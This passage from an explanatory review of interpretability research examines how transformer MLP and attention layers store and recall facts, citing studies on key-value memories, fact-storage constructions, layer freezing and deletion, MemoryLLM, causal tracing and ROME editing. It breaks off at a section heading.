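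A second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), examined whether a value favours a group of related words rather than a single next word. Annotators looked at the 30 top-scoring words for each of 160 values from the same 16-layer model and 120 from GPT-2 small, and marked any pattern that at least four words shared. One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom".

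In GPT-2, 37 per cent of the values' top words belonged to such a group, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors of similar size. In the 16-layer model, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. The random vectors are a needed control because people find patterns in random lists too, though rarely patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, 25 per cent of the real values' top words belonged to a semantic group, compared with 4 per cent for the random vectors. These groups appeared in every layer, unlike the agreement with the next word.

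Geva and colleagues also picked ten values in GPT-2 that favour words such as "safe" and "thank" and forced their neurons to fire strongly. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. The model also got slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rising from 21.7 to 25.3. This is causal evidence that the values push the output in the direction their top words suggest, but it doesn't show when the neurons would fire without the intervention.

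The further claim that MLP layers promote good candidates rather than eliminate bad ones is harder to assess. It rests on whether strongly active neurons raise or lower a word's logit, but the softmax depends only on differences between logits. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit for "dog" and 3 to every other word's logit therefore makes "dog" less likely. In the last few layers, some neurons also pushed the leading candidate strongly downwards.

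### Are neurons the right entries?

Both studies treat one neuron as one entry in the memory. More recent results make this look doubtful, although the obvious replacements also have problems. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares raw neurons with sparse autoencoders and with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active substitutes trained to imitate an MLP layer using units that are easier to interpret. One of the researchers examined 50 units of each kind from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, without knowing which kind each was, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the raw neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder's units and 23 of the transcoder's.

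In the 2020 study, by contrast, every neuron had at least one pattern. But the two studies used different models and different standards, and in the 2020 study three similar fragments out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern. The later study had a single annotator and 50 units of each kind, so the difference between 36 and 35 is too small to be meaningful, and even the transcoder's lead is only suggestive.

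An automatic test gave similar results. A language model summarised what activates each unit, then used the summary to predict whether the unit would fire on new text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, raw neurons scored 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder 0.78. Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.68, so the autoencoder's lead over this baseline is about three times as large as the raw neurons'. The uncertainty reported for each score, around 0.25, is larger than any of these gaps. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77, but those ten accounted for just 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 per cent for the sparse autoencoder.

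The methods also find different units. Only 3 per cent of the transcoder's units had an output vector closely aligned with that of some neuron, and 66 per cent resembled no neuron. The transcoder may have split the neurons' mixed roles into simpler parts or produced units that the layer doesn't use, and the comparison can't show which.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, approached the question without labelling anything. A memory with many entries should need only a few of them for any one input. Mixture-of-experts layers have this property by design, so he tested whether one could imitate an ordinary trained MLP layer:

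1. Run Wikipedia text through a model and record about four million inputs to its middle MLP layer, with the layer's outputs.
2. Train two kinds of imitation on these pairs. One is a smaller ordinary MLP layer. The other has a small part that is always active and up to 100,000 single-neuron experts, of which it uses only a few for each input.
3. Compare how much of the variance in the outputs each imitation fails to reproduce with the same number of active neurons.

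In some cases in Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, two of the three models, the mixture of experts matched the ordinary imitation with an eighth as many active neurons. It had little or no advantage on random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The sparsity therefore depends on the inputs that text produces and can't be discovered from the layer's weights alone.

This supports one part of the memory analogy, that each input needs only a small amount of machinery. But the experts are newly trained neurons, so a good imitation doesn't show that the original layer has matching entries. All three models are also small, with at most 410 million parameters. The best imitation of the smallest model split its active neurons evenly between the always-active part and the experts, which is less like a lookup than using the experts alone. Boix-Adsera thinks this split probably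 helps because it makes training easier.

### How many parameters does a fact cost?

Another way to understand storage is to build an MLP layer that stores a given list of facts and count its parameters. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say that a layer stores the list if, for every key, the layer's output has a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other answer's. This is the same comparison as in the currency example.

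Storing $F$ facts with $V$ possible answers each takes at least $F \log_2 V$ bits, because there are $V^F$ possible lists of answers to tell apart. For 1,000 facts with 1,000 possible answers each, that is about 10 bits per fact. Giving each fact its own neuron is simple but very wasteful. In GPT-2 small, it would take 1,536 weights per fact, 768 for the key and 768 for the value.

The construction in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) is easy to follow but uses even more neurons, with three for every possible pair of subject and answer, whether or not a fact connects them. The input is the sum of two vectors, such as those for "France" and "capital". All the vectors are at right angles to each other, and every country has a different capital.

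The neuron for France and Paris has a key that contains both "France" and "capital", so its match is 2. For Rome, the neuron for France and Rome matches "France" with 1, and the neuron for Italy and Rome matches "capital" with 1. If these matches are simply added, Paris and Rome tie at 2. Huang and colleagues use squaring as the non-linear function, which gives Paris 4 and Rome 1 + 1 = 2. One neuron that matches both parts of the question then scores higher than two neurons that match one part each. The other two neurons in each set of three let the same layer return a missing country or relation.

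With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, this layer needs three million neurons, while GPT-2 small has 36,864 across all its MLP layers. Huang and colleagues chose this design because it simplifies their proofs, and they note that storage takes far fewer neurons if the vectors are allowed to overlap.

Garcia and colleagues construct a layer that does this. Its neurons multiply two random projections of the input, $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B(Ax \odot Gx)$, where $A$ and $G$ are random matrices. With enough neurons, the match between two inputs approaches the square of their dot product. In the currency example, squaring turns each overlap of 0.6 into 0.36. "Franc" then scores 0.72 for Austria while "euro" still scores 1, so the layer answers correctly without a threshold.

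The matrix $B$ stores each fact as a pattern across all the neurons in this layer, so no single neuron has a key for Austria. If the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the parameter count grows in proportion to $F \log F$, the same rate as the lower limit. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 facts therefore takes about 2.15 times as many parameters. Trained language models seem to follow the same scaling, which single-neuron storage does not explain.

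Parameter counts that grow at the same rate can still differ by large constant factors. An earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the most efficient version that Garcia and colleagues built. That version needs 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP layer that learned the same facts by ordinary training, so trained layers must use a more parameter-efficient method than any of these explicit designs.

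Dugan and colleagues show that the size of MLP layer required also depends on the answers' vectors. Suppose the correct answer is "euro", whose vector is (1, 0), and the vector for "franc" is (2, 0). Writing the vector for "euro" into the stream gives "euro" a score of 1 and "franc" a score of 2. Writing (−1, 0) gives them −1 and −2, so "euro" scores higher. A value therefore doesn't have to resemble the answer it produces. In their experiments, a measure of how easily the answers' vectors can be told apart predicted the required size, with an $R^2$ above 97 per cent for both constructed and trained layers.

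In a transformer, the MLP layer also has to work with imperfect inputs. Garcia and colleagues placed trained fact-storing MLP layers of increasing width after a frozen attention layer, which had to pick out one key from a sequence of junk tokens. Each MLP layer alone returned the correct output for every exact query once its smallest margin was above zero. The two layers together needed a clearly larger margin because the attention layer passed on some of the junk. Capacity measured on exact queries therefore overstates what a transformer can use. The experiments used synthetic facts and a single transformer block, so it is unclear how closely the MLP layers of a large pretrained model resemble the ones tested.

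### Where the memory analogy breaks down

Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten exactly as a memory. For a sufficiently large and varied set of inputs, the layer's output for any new input equals a weighted sum of its outputs for that set. Because this holds even for a layer with random weights, it can't be evidence that a particular layer stores facts.

Keys and values have the same form whether a layer stores associations or computes a function, so researchers have to test how the layer handles new inputs to distinguish the two. For example, two ReLU neurons with keys 1 and −1, each with the value 1, compute the absolute value of a number $x$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. These neurons could be described as a memory with two entries, but they give the right answer for −7.3 without having stored anything about that number, whereas a stored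 list of currencies is useless for a country that isn't on it.

Even when a layer stores something, its answer may not be in any single neuron. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68 per cent of cases, the word that a layer's total output favoured most was not the top word of any of its neurons. For example, if one neuron adds 3 to the score for "euro" and 2 to the score for "franc", and another adds 3 to "yen" and 2 to "franc", the sum favours "franc" with 4. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of", which suggests that single neurons hold mainly frequent, simple continuations.

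The layer's output is then added to the residual stream. In most cases, the stream's top word stayed the same after this addition, even though a different word ranked highest in the layer's output. When the stream's top word did change, it rarely became the layer's top word. It usually became a third word that had not ranked first in either the earlier stream or the layer's output.

Some neurons don't seem to retrieve anything. The 2022 study found a small group in the upper layers whose values give high scores to rare, unlikely words, and which are often active when the model's prediction is already settled. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons pass the prediction on without changing its most likely words. Labelling the neurons by their own highest-scoring words would suggest that they store obscure vocabulary.

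## What does a transformer lose when its MLP layers are removed, frozen or swapped?

A transformer without working MLP layers mostly loses associations that it would otherwise have memorised. It can still find and copy information from the current text. Researchers reached this conclusion by training models without MLP layers, freezing the layers at random values, deleting them after training and exchanging their weights. But the size of the loss depends on the amount of training. After enough repetitions, attention layers can store about as much per parameter as MLP layers do.

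### What attention can compute on its own

A stack of attention layers with nothing else makes all positions alike. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and averaging pulls vectors together. As the vectors become more similar, so do the attention weights at different positions, and the next layer's averages differ even less. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens. Let $r_L$ measure how far the vectors after $L$ layers are from being identical. With one head per layer,

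$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, r_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights. If $c = 1$ and $r_0 = 0.5$, the distance is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Researchers call this rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank one. A fully collapsed model would have to make the same prediction at every position.

Real transformers avoid rank collapse mainly because they have skip connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If every head added nothing, the original vectors would pass through unchanged. MLP layers can only slow the collapse, by pushing similar vectors further apart. When the three researchers removed the skip connections from three trained language models, the vectors converged rapidly even though the MLP layers were still there. They point out that this test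 is a little unfair, because it gave the MLP layers inputs very different from those in training. The theorem gives no reason to expect rank collapse in a language model that is missing only its MLP layers.

In principle, attention heads can even replace MLP layers exactly. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved this for layers whose activation function is SiLU, defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$ with $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. (A rescaled SiLU also matches GPT-2's GELU to within about 0.02.) Their construction uses one head per neuron. The head can attend only to its own position and to an added "bias token" that is the same for every text. If the neuron's input is $a$, the head works as follows:

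1. It gives its own position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-a$. The softmax turns these into weights of $\sigma(a)$ and $1-\sigma(a)$.
2. The value at its own position is $a$ times the neuron's output vector, and the value at the bias token is zero.
3. The weighted sum is $a\,\sigma(a)$ times the output vector, which is exactly what the neuron would have written.

For $a = 2$, the head puts a weight of 0.88 on its own position and writes 1.76 times the output vector. For $a = -2$, the weight is 0.12 and the head writes −0.24 times the vector.

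Huben and Morris hope this will let researchers apply methods for attention-only models to MLP layers, but it probably wouldn't help much. The new heads copy nothing from one position to another, and their attention patterns only show how strongly each neuron fires, which researchers could already measure. Each head also has the same input and output vectors as the neuron it replaces, so a neuron that fires on both cooking instructions and the names of rivers becomes a head that responds to both.

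Replacing each MLP neuron with an attention head would formally make path expansion work again, but fixing these heads' attention weights is the same as freezing the neurons, which doesn't explain why each neuron is on. GPT-2 small would also need 36,864 of these heads on top of its 144 ordinary ones, raising the number of paths from about 23 trillion to about $10^{55}$. The equivalence only shows what attention heads could compute with hand-set weights, so researchers have to train models to find out what heads learn to compute.

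### Freezing the MLP layers before training

In 2025, Yihe Dong, first author on the rank-collapse paper, worked with a different team to compare the two kinds of layer. They trained small Llama-style models from scratch while keeping some weights at their random starting values. In one variant, they froze all the MLP weights. In another, they froze the query and key matrices, so the heads could learn what to copy but had to use a random rule for matching positions. In a third, they replaced the attention weights with fixed random numbers that did not depend on the text.

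Two of the tasks require the model to look things up in its input. In the retrieval task, the input lists up to 30 random key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must return the matching value. Multi-step induction chains several such lookups, in the style of an induction head. The memorisation task instead requires the model to learn 262,144 fixed pairs during training. Each value is a random number from 1 to 512, so it carries 9 bits and the model can't use a pattern to predict it.

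| Variant | Retrieval | Multi-step induction | Memorisation | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trainable | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLP layers | 100% | 99.89% | 19% | 1.13 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% | 2.25 |
| Fixed random attention weights | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% | 2.18 |

The last column multiplies the total information in the list, 2.36 million bits, by the model's accuracy and divides by the number of trainable parameters. For the variant with frozen MLP layers, this is 0.19 × 2,359,296 / 394,880, or 1.13. (One passage in the paper attaches this number to frozen queries and keys, but the formula and the paper's own table agree on frozen MLP layers.)

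With frozen MLP layers, the model retrieves information from its input almost perfectly but memorises badly, while with fixed random attention weights it memorises fairly well but fails at retrieval. Together, these results are better evidence for a division of labour between attention and MLP layers than either result alone, because they rule out the explanation that memorisation is the harder task and any damage to the model would impair it.

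However, freezing the MLP layers also halves the number of trainable parameters, from 790,400 to 394,880. Accuracy fell by a factor of 5.3. Having fewer trainable parameters accounts for a factor of 2, and each remaining one storing less accounts for a factor of 2.6. The second factor might be an underestimate, because the fully trainable model had learned the whole list and could not have scored higher than 2.98.

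A frozen MLP layer is still a random non-linear function, so freezing a layer is a different experiment from removing it. A random neuron can respond to a combination of two inputs, and trained components after it can learn to use that response. The fact-storing layer that Garcia and colleagues built also has random input weights, but it needs carefully chosen output weights, and in this experiment the output weights are frozen too. But a random layer also adds noise to the residual stream, which the rest of the model has to compensate for. The 19 per cent is far above the 0.2 per cent expected from guessing, but we can't infer from it how a model with no MLP layers would have done.

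Attention also matters for memorisation. Freezing the queries and keys removes only 8 per cent of the trainable parameters but lowers accuracy to 69 per cent. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of layer collaborate, with the MLP layers contributing more. That seems right for this task, but it is less clear how much it matters for ordinary text, because their comparison on Wikipedia articles and educational web pages covers the two attention variants but not the frozen MLP layers.

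### Deleting an MLP layer after training

Deleting an MLP layer from a trained model can improve its answers, at least by some standards. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on a task with two competing answers. The task uses single characters, but suppose they are words and the trigger is "to". In each training sequence, half of the trigger's occurrences precede a target specific to that sequence, such as "Mary", and the other half precede "the", which is the same in every sequence. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict what comes next.

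The model can learn to predict "the" from the current word alone, but to predict "Mary" it has to look back at what followed "to" earlier in the sequence. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of prediction a distributional association and the second in-context reasoning, although the second only requires copying a word.

After training, the full model gave "the" a probability of about 0.5, the correct value. When Chen and colleagues deleted the second MLP layer, the probability of the sequence's own target rose to about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to places where the target followed the trigger and ignored those where "the" followed it. So the MLP layer stored the fixed association between the trigger and "the", while attention copied the target from the sequence. The model also learned the fixed association before it learned to copy.

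Whether the deletion improves the model depends on the test. Chen and colleagues evaluated the models on sequences without the competing word, so "Mary" was always right. On data like the training set, the best possible prediction is the even split that the full model learned and the deletion removed, with an average loss of 0.69. If the reduced model kept giving the target a probability of 0.98, its loss on the same data would be at least 1.97.

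Their experiment was partly an attempt to explain a puzzling result in larger models. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, had found that discarding parts of a trained model's weight matrices often improves its performance on reasoning tasks. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction or LASER, starts by writing a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

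LASER splits a weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction of the input and write one direction of the output. It keeps the largest pieces and drops the rest. According to Chen and colleagues, it worked best on MLP matrices in fairly late layers, and for many datasets keeping less than a fifth of the pieces worked best.

They illustrate the effect with Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and the prompt "Madrid is located in". The first two columns of numbers are theirs. The last shows what the probabilities would have been if LASER had lowered "the" and "a" and every other word had gained in proportion:

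| Next word | Full model | After LASER | If only "the" and "a" had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

"Southern" and "northern" end up about where the simple calculation puts them. "Spain" gains much more than the calculation predicts, and the probability lost by "the" and "a" accounts for a little under half of its rise. The components LASER removed must also have been lowering the probability of "Spain" relative to the other words.

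As in the smaller experiment, the full model's top prediction was reasonable, since "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is a good sentence. Even if the MLP layers supply "the", the example doesn't show that attention supplies "Spain". LASER only trims matrices, so the larger pieces of the trimmed layer and all the other MLP layers remain, and any of them could be where the model links Madrid to Spain. Chen and colleagues count factual recall as reasoning because it combines "Madrid" with "located in", but that definition doesn't establish which component stores the fact.

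### Putting old MLP weights back

If an MLP layer stores particular memories, moving its weights into another model should move the memories too. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested this with models that had one attention layer followed by an MLP:

1. Train a model for 40,000 steps on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, some of which appear much more often than others. Save the weights.
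2. Train the same model for another 40,000 steps on a fresh set of random sequences. It learns many of these and forgets the old ones.
3. Combine the new attention weights with the old MLP weights, and test the hybrid on the old sequences without any further training.

The hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance. Its attention weights came from a model that could no longer recall those sequences, so this is fairly direct evidence that the MLP weights held information about particular sequences. The result also means the new attention layer still produced inputs the old MLP could use, even after 40,000 steps of training on unrelated data.

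Nguyen and colleagues showed a transformer 1,000 unfamiliar sequences and trained a simple classifier to identify each sequence from the attention layer's output. The classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time from early in training. With the MLP's output, it never reached 50 per cent. The heads had learned to attend to fixed sets of positions, which produces a kind of fingerprint for any sequence, old or new. The MLP then learned which bit should follow each fingerprint.

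If this is right, a model shouldn't need to relearn the fingerprints for new data. It did learn the second set of sequences much faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some of them after a single presentation. Models whose attention weights were fixed at zero failed to learn the sequences at all, because the MLP had no fingerprint to use.

Guessing gets half of the bits right, so a model can do "better than chance" and still recall the sequences poorly. The experiment also lacks the reverse swap, with old attention weights and the new MLP. If that hybrid recalled the old sequences equally well, the evidence that the MLP stores them would be much weaker. Random bits have no grammar or meaning, so a model can only memorise them. It is unclear whether the same division between attention and MLP would appear with other data or in a deep model that can spread both jobs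 over many layers.

### How much can attention store?

Models trained without any MLP layers are an exception to the pattern so far, in which MLP layers store associations and attention looks things up. When Chen and colleagues trained such a model on the task with "Mary" and "the", it still learned the fixed association, but stored it in a single direction of the attention layer's value matrix. When "the" was rare enough, a low-rank approximation like the one in LASER could remove the association.

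One theoretical reason to expect this is that a plain matrix can store many more pairs than it has dimensions, as long as the right answer only has to score highest and the overlaps between pairs are small. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) trained plain matrices and MLP layers as memories and measured the largest number of pairs each could return with at least 99 per cent accuracy. For both, this number grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

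The output-value circuits of a transformer's heads could therefore hold many facts between them. But the experiment used full matrices, and a single head's circuit in GPT-2 small has a rank of at most 64 out of 768, so the result doesn't directly apply to one head.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the capacity of whole models. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, and wrote short biographies from templates. Excluding the name, each person's details amount to 47.6 bits. They trained GPT-2-style models of different sizes on the biographies and calculated from each model's loss how many bits it had learned.

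In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, a model with 10 million parameters could hold the details of roughly 420,000 people. Removing every MLP layer barely changed the number of bits stored per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that, "contrary to conventional beliefs", attention layers can also store knowledge.

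When each fact appeared only 100 times, ordinary models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLP layers lowered this by a factor of more than 1.5. Much smaller MLP layers were enough to avoid the loss. So in this setting, MLP layers help more by letting the model learn facts from fewer repetitions than by giving it room for more facts. This matters because many facts, probably including the birthplaces of minor poets, are rare in real training data.

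Deleting the MLP layers of GPT-2 small without replacing them would shrink the model from 123.5 to 66.9 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, its capacity would fall from 247 to 134 million bits. A model without MLP layers can match an ordinary one only if it has more or wider attention layers to make up for the missing parameters.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 19 per cent that Dong and colleagues found for frozen MLP layers. Any of several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Keeping random layers may do more harm than removing them, the lists of facts are structured differently, and the models may have trained for different numbers of repetitions. Training the small models on Dong and colleagues' list with the MLP layers deleted, for both short and long periods, would help to identify the cause.

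Absolute estimates of bits per parameter depend heavily on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 for GPT-style models, while Nguyen and colleagues got between 0.5 and 1 for their random sequences. Comparing two architectures within one study is therefore more informative than comparing results across studies.

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that attention layers can store facts in a model without MLP layers, but this doesn't establish where a model with both kinds of layer stores them. Training may still put most facts into the MLP layers, as it did with the fixed association in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

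Storage aside, attention-only models can do more computation than one might expect. Adhikari used a symbolic version of the Mary and John task, with sequences such as "John Mary Mary", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. A model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5. A model with two heads in its single layer, and no more parameters, got every answer right.

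The first head in this model mostly raised the scores of both names equally, and the second mostly raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. If the first head adds 1 to both "John" and "Mary", and the second adds 1 to "John" and subtracts 1 from "Mary", then "John" totals 2 and "Mary" totals 0. Adding the two signals in the residual stream is enough, so no MLP layer has to combine them.

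However, the experiment used only six names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60. No sequences were held back for testing, so a model that had memorised the 60 answers would have scored just as well. Adhikari's analysis of the heads makes memorisation less likely, but the experiment shows at most that attention can solve a very small version of the task.

### MLP layers that see only one token

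MLP layers in an ordinary transformer do two things that the experiments so far have trouble separating. They store information, and they respond to combinations of things that attention has brought to the same position. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, kept the first function and blocked the second. In their design, every MLP layer receives only the embedding $e$ of the current token:

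$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h) + \mathrm{MLP}(e).$$

The MLP layer at "Peace" therefore produces the same output in "Nobel Peace" as in "War and Peace". It can store what usually goes with "Peace", but it can't detect the pair "Nobel Peace". Since the vocabulary is finite, one can compute every MLP output in advance and replace the layers with a lookup table, which makes them much easier to study than ordinary MLP layers. Jaiswal and colleagues found that in a model with a billion parameters, similar tokens, such as personal names or place names, activate similar sets of neurons.

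The cost of this restriction is a rough measure of how much an MLP layer gains from seeing the context. Jaiswal and colleagues trained several models on 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Model | Total parameters | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 737 million | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 22.08 | 29.98 |
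| Ordinary transformer | 265 million | 23.19 | 32.22 |

The restricted model is clearly worse than an ordinary transformer of the same total size. On web text, its performance is closer to that of an ordinary transformer with about a third as many parameters. The context-free MLP layers are still useful, but most of what a larger ordinary model gains seems to require layers that use information from more than one token. Comparing models by total size is harsh on the restricted model in one respect, because its lookup tables let it run with much less compute. Only 245 million of its parameters need to be active, and it does better than an ordinary model of about that size.

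Jaiswal and colleagues also reduced the output of the MLP layers in a trained MemoryLLM model by multiplying it by a number below 1. They divided their benchmarks into tasks that mainly require recall and those that mainly require reasoning. When they halved the MLP output, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions in the recall group, fell from 51.6 to 31.7 per cent. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 70.2 to 68.0 per cent.

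This agrees with the idea that MLP layers matter most for stored knowledge, but the grouping exaggerates the difference. Winogrande, one of the reasoning tasks, offers two options, and the intact model got just 52.3 per cent right, so its accuracy could hardly fall any further. The recall group includes LAMBADA, in which the model must guess the last word of a passage from the wider context. This seems to test reading at least as much as recall.

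A fairer comparison uses only tasks on which the intact model scored well above chance. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on ARC-Easy and 50 per cent on PIQA. Halving the MLP output removed about 75 per cent of the model's lead over guessing on ARC-Easy and 11 per cent on PIQA. A large difference remains, but it now rests on two benchmarks.

Jaiswal and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance while keeping the lookup tables. They moved three eighths of the MLP parameters into a separate component that reads the residual stream, as an ordinary MLP layer does. The other five eighths could remain a fixed table with one entry per token and layer. The resulting model, with about 1.2 billion parameters in total and 150 billion tokens of training, came close to the performance of an ordinary transformer of the same size.

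## By what steps does a model recall a fact?

To recall a fact, a language model first uses mainly its MLP layers to look up many things it has learned about the subject. It then uses mainly its attention heads to select the one that completes the prompt. The evidence for this comes from ordinary pretrained models, unlike most of the experiments in which researchers froze or removed MLP layers.

GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The Space Needle is the subject, the words after it express the relation, and "Seattle" is the answer. If we treat each word as one token, the two positions that matter most are "Needle", where the model first has the subject's full name, and "of", where it has to predict the answer.

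Attention can't use later tokens, so when the MLP layers process "Needle", the model has no information about the question that follows. What they look up there can't depend on whether the question is about who designed the Space Needle, how tall it is, or something else.

### Tracing the answer back to the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the components that supply the answer. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching:

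1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every component at every position.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved output of one component at one position. Record how much of the lost probability returns.

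Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the normal run and 8.5 per cent in the noisy one. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, this recovered an average of at most 6.6 percentage points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs recovered 8.0 points, more than restoring MLP outputs did.

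The saved attention output at "of" comes from a run in which the earlier layers had already processed "Needle" correctly, so it includes whatever they looked up, and restoring it skips the lookup. The 8.0 points therefore don't mean that attention contributes more of the fact than the MLP layers do.

To separate the MLP layers' contribution more clearly, Meng and colleagues restored the entire residual stream at the last subject token in one layer, but held all MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. Restoring the stream in a low layer now had little effect, while restoring it in a higher layer still helped the model recall the fact. They found no such difference between layers when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. So in the low layers, the stream contains the subject's name but not yet the fact, and the model needs the middle MLP layers to retrieve the fact from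 the name.

Individual prompts vary considerably around these averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was "Windows", perhaps because that word alone identifies Microsoft as the developer. When Meng and colleagues chose the best position and group of MLP layers separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 23.6 per cent, close to the original 27.0, but choosing the best of many noisy measurements inflates the result.

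### Rewriting one fact

If a middle MLP layer can produce "Seattle" from "Space Needle", changing the layer's weights should be enough to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the pattern of activations across all the neurons in the layer at "Needle", averaged over 50 different beginnings of the text. In the key-value reading described earlier, each neuron instead has its own key.

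The value $v_*$ is an output for the layer that makes the model answer "Paris". Meng and colleagues find it by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". They then replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer now writes the new value for the Space Needle. The matrix $C$ records which neurons tend to be active in ordinary text, and it protects other facts. For another key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, but only by the fraction

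$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Suppose the layer has two neurons. "Needle" activates both, so $k_* = (1, 1)$, and another landmark activates only the first, so $k = (1, 0)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the other landmark's output moves half as far as the Space Needle's. If the first neuron's average squared activation is four times the second's, and we ignore correlations between them, it moves only a fifth as far (0.25/1.25). This is because the edit now relies mainly on the second neuron, which is more specific to the Space Needle.

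Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. They tested whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, both in the original wording and in paraphrases, and whether similar subjects (such as other landmarks in Seattle) kept their old answer:

| Model | New answer preferred | New answer preferred in paraphrases | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
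| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning also inserts the fact, but it damages many related facts. ROME mostly avoids this damage. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, the same wrong answer as before the edit.

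The percentages in the table compare only two answers, so they overstate how strongly the model favors the new answer. The new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording but 62.7 in paraphrases. The edits also work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location in the model does not change the model's answer when it is asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.

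Edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to where the traces had peaked. This shows that a middle MLP layer can hold a fact in a form that the rest of the model can use. Whether the original fact was stored in that layer is more controversial, because *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that edits can also succeed in layers that tracing does not identify. The formula needs only a matrix, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to Mamba, which is not a transformer.

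### From subject to answer in three steps

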